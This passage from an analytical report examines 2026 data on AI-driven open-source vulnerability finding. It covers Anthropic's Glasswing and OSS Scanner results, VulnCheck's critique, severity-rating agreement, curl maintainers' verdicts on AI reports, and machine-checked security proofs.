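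VulnCheck questions how the rate could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while the ledger accumulated 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. A duplicate is usually a real bug that Anthropic entered twice, and Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it replaces it with an edited one, so neither number is a count of false alarms. Duplicates still waste maintainers' time, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of the findings it reported were duplicates of its other findings.

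Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites VulnCheck's review, in which 217 findings had been fixed and maintainers had received another 4,866. Garrity mainly complains that the number fixed had risen by only 15 in two months, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates.

That comparison depends on which count of fixes one uses. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the dashboard lists 629 patched findings, of which only 217 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noticed the same mismatch earlier, with 421 on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By the dashboard's count, maintainers released fixes for about 208 more findings over those two months, rather than the 15 in the ledger.

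Still, 629 is only 12% of the findings that maintainers had received. Some of the delay is normal, because the number of reports had grown quickly. A post archived by Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard's totals from May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings and knew of 97 patches. Maintainers also have limited time, and eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some asked Anthropic to slow down. The low number of fixes therefore reflects a growing backlog and doesn't show that the unfixed findings are wrong.

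VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knows of attacks that used two of them. Garrity takes this as evidence that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. It may be, but flaws are reported privately so that developers can fix them before anyone attacks, and a successful programme should therefore have few exploited findings even if the flaws were dangerous. Some attacks also go unnoticed.

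Both companies have something to sell. Anthropic benefits if its models look powerful, and Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

### Claude's severity ratings

Anthropic also compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside security companies. This is one of the largest published comparisons of its kind, with 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Companies: critical | Companies: high | Companies: medium | Companies: low |
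|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's and the companies' ratings matched exactly for 88.0% of findings and were within one level of each other for 97.9%. The figures in the table give a kappa of about 0.78, which also indicates good agreement. The companies lowered 169 of Claude's ratings and raised 56, and they agreed with only 170 of the 302 that Claude had called critical.

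This agreement looks much better than that among the vulnerability raters in the CVSS study. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the companies saw Claude's rating before they chose their own. If they did, they may have kept Claude's unless they had a clear reason to change it.

Maintainers agreed with Claude much less than the outside companies did. In September, Garrity looked at the findings in the ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to projects' own severity rules, which Claude doesn't see when it rates a finding. This is plausible, since a maintainer knows how people use the software and which attackers the project tries to protect against. However, the outside companies are supposed to take the same context into account, and they mostly agreed with Claude. The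 two comparisons also cover different findings, so some of the difference between maintainers and companies may come from which flaws the maintainers had rated by then.

Writing down what each severity level means can reduce such disagreements. In its code-scanning product, Anthropic reserves "critical" for flaws that anyone can exploit over a network, without a login, a victim's action or special conditions, and that let the attacker both read and change data. Claude applies this definition using a description of the threats to the particular project. The rating then depends on facts that people can check, although they still have to agree on the description of the threats.

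### What curl's maintainers decided

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, publish an unusually detailed record of their decisions. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's founder, reports that AI reports of invented problems have practically disappeared since the spring of 2026. The project received hundreds of reports in the months before October, all made with some help from AI, and most described actual problems. Stenberg's remaining criticisms are that the reports are far too long and that models, like human reporters, are bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

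Results have varied a lot between systems. In May, Mythos produced five findings that it considered confirmed. By Garrity's summary, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability, which curl rated low. By late August, neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security was finding anything more. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that his company, Aisle, then searched the same code and sent 29 reports, six of which led to CVEs within days. This is Aisle's own account, but Stenberg had published the other systems' empty results beforehand. So even a strong model's failure to find anything is weak evidence that the code is secure.

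Aisle has found more published vulnerabilities in curl than anyone else. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) counts 35 over about a year and praises the findings as detailed and accurate. He also mentions the skilled team behind the tools, so the record doesn't show what the AI would have achieved alone.

In November curl received a batch of 45 supposed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic had launched the month before. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) presents it as a fast track for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws and are willing to receive findings that no person has reviewed. Claude had rated one of the 45 as medium and the rest as low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

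| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

On the same 45 reports, the scanner's precision was 91% when the standard was "find the bugs" and 11% when it was "find the vulnerabilities". The maintainers who reviewed the reports agreed with the scanner about most of the code but disagreed about whether the problems mattered for security.

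curl's own standard was also changing. The project had recently decided to be stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains that reports with no security risk get the same label as those with a risk too small to be called low. Some of the 36 "ordinary bugs" might therefore have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Individual verdicts moved too. VulnCheck's review, published while the maintainers were still working through the batch, lists six confirmed vulnerabilities, 19 rejected ones and nine undecided. The final total was five, so the maintainers had apparently changed their minds about at least one.

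False alarms can do more than waste time. The report that was completely wrong described curl's correct approach as vulnerable, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A system that automatically applied every suggestion would have made curl less secure.

Workload is now curl's main problem. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity problems in public, so outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this a survival measure for overloaded maintainers. After the November batch, he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part in OSS Scanner if the findings remained so trivial.

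Results from curl may not generalise well, because people and AI systems have examined its code so often that the remaining flaws are probably minor. The same scanner might find more serious flaws in a less closely studied project.

Other organisations check the findings before they send them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This moves the checking from maintainers to the organisations. Anthropic names human validation as its own bottleneck in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

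### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Developers can avoid much of this argument if they state exactly what "secure" means and prove that the program meets the definition. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found, because a false statement cannot be proved. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

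A small program called a proof checker examines every step of such a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs a particularly good task for language models. If the model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Nobody needs to judge whether the argument sounds convincing, and it doesn't matter whether the same model wrote both the code and the proof.

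The guarantee covers only the property that somebody wrote down. In one of Anthropic's examples, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs (ones that do one thing at a time) built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is much stronger than a test, which tries only some of those inputs. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, other uses of the library, or other kinds of flaw, such as giving a file to the wrong user.

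The earlier C function `show_label`, which copies text into a 32-character space without checking its length, shows why the wording matters. Someone could prove that the function never overflows if the text has at most 31 characters, which leaves room for the marker that ends the text, and that the current program is safe because all three callers check the length. Nobody could prove that the function is safe for every text, because longer text overflows the space. Two reviewers who disagreed about whether to report the missing check could accept all three statements, and each would then have to say which one the project should require.

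A proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. In the LSCBench tasks with unstated policies, proving that the program followed the written specification would have left the flaws in place.

### Does finding flaws help a model avoid them?

Models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities in existing code. Anthropic's launch post for OSS Scanner reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Yet on LSCBench, even the best-performing agents left a flaw in more than 70% of their working programs when the request didn't mention security.

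The two figures come from different tasks and models, so the gap between them doesn't measure anything in particular. It is also unsurprising, because finding flaws and avoiding them take different abilities. A bug finder can examine thousands of places, be wrong about many and still be useful for the few it gets right, while whoever writes a program has to avoid every serious flaw.

OpenAI's reviewer provides more direct evidence that models don't use all of their critical ability when they write. Authors acted on nearly half of its comments on Codex's own pull requests. The reviewer should have found less if the writer had already applied everything the reviewer could work out. However, these comments cover all kinds of bugs, and OpenAI doesn't give separate figures for security.

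Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a good repair. Stenberg reports that some of the patches that came with the 45 curl findings were almost exactly right, but that people more often had to work out the fix themselves.

Secure coding has also improved. On Endor Labs' leaderboard, the best recent joint rate was more than three times that of Claude Opus 4.6 in March. Practice at finding bugs may have contributed, but the newer models are also better at programming in general, and the companies haven't published enough about their training to separate the causes. A proper test would be to train two copies of the same model, only one to find vulnerabilities, and then attack the programs that both write.

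The records from OpenAI, Anthropic and curl contain no such comparison. They also can't show how many flaws remain in the code, or how many a team of human experts would have found with the same time and money. Trębacz and colleagues have seen a drop in how many accepted pull requests later need a bug fix, which is encouraging because it measures an outcome rather than an opinion. But OpenAI's coding models and its engineers' working habits were changing at the same time, and there was no comparison group of similar projects without the reviewer.
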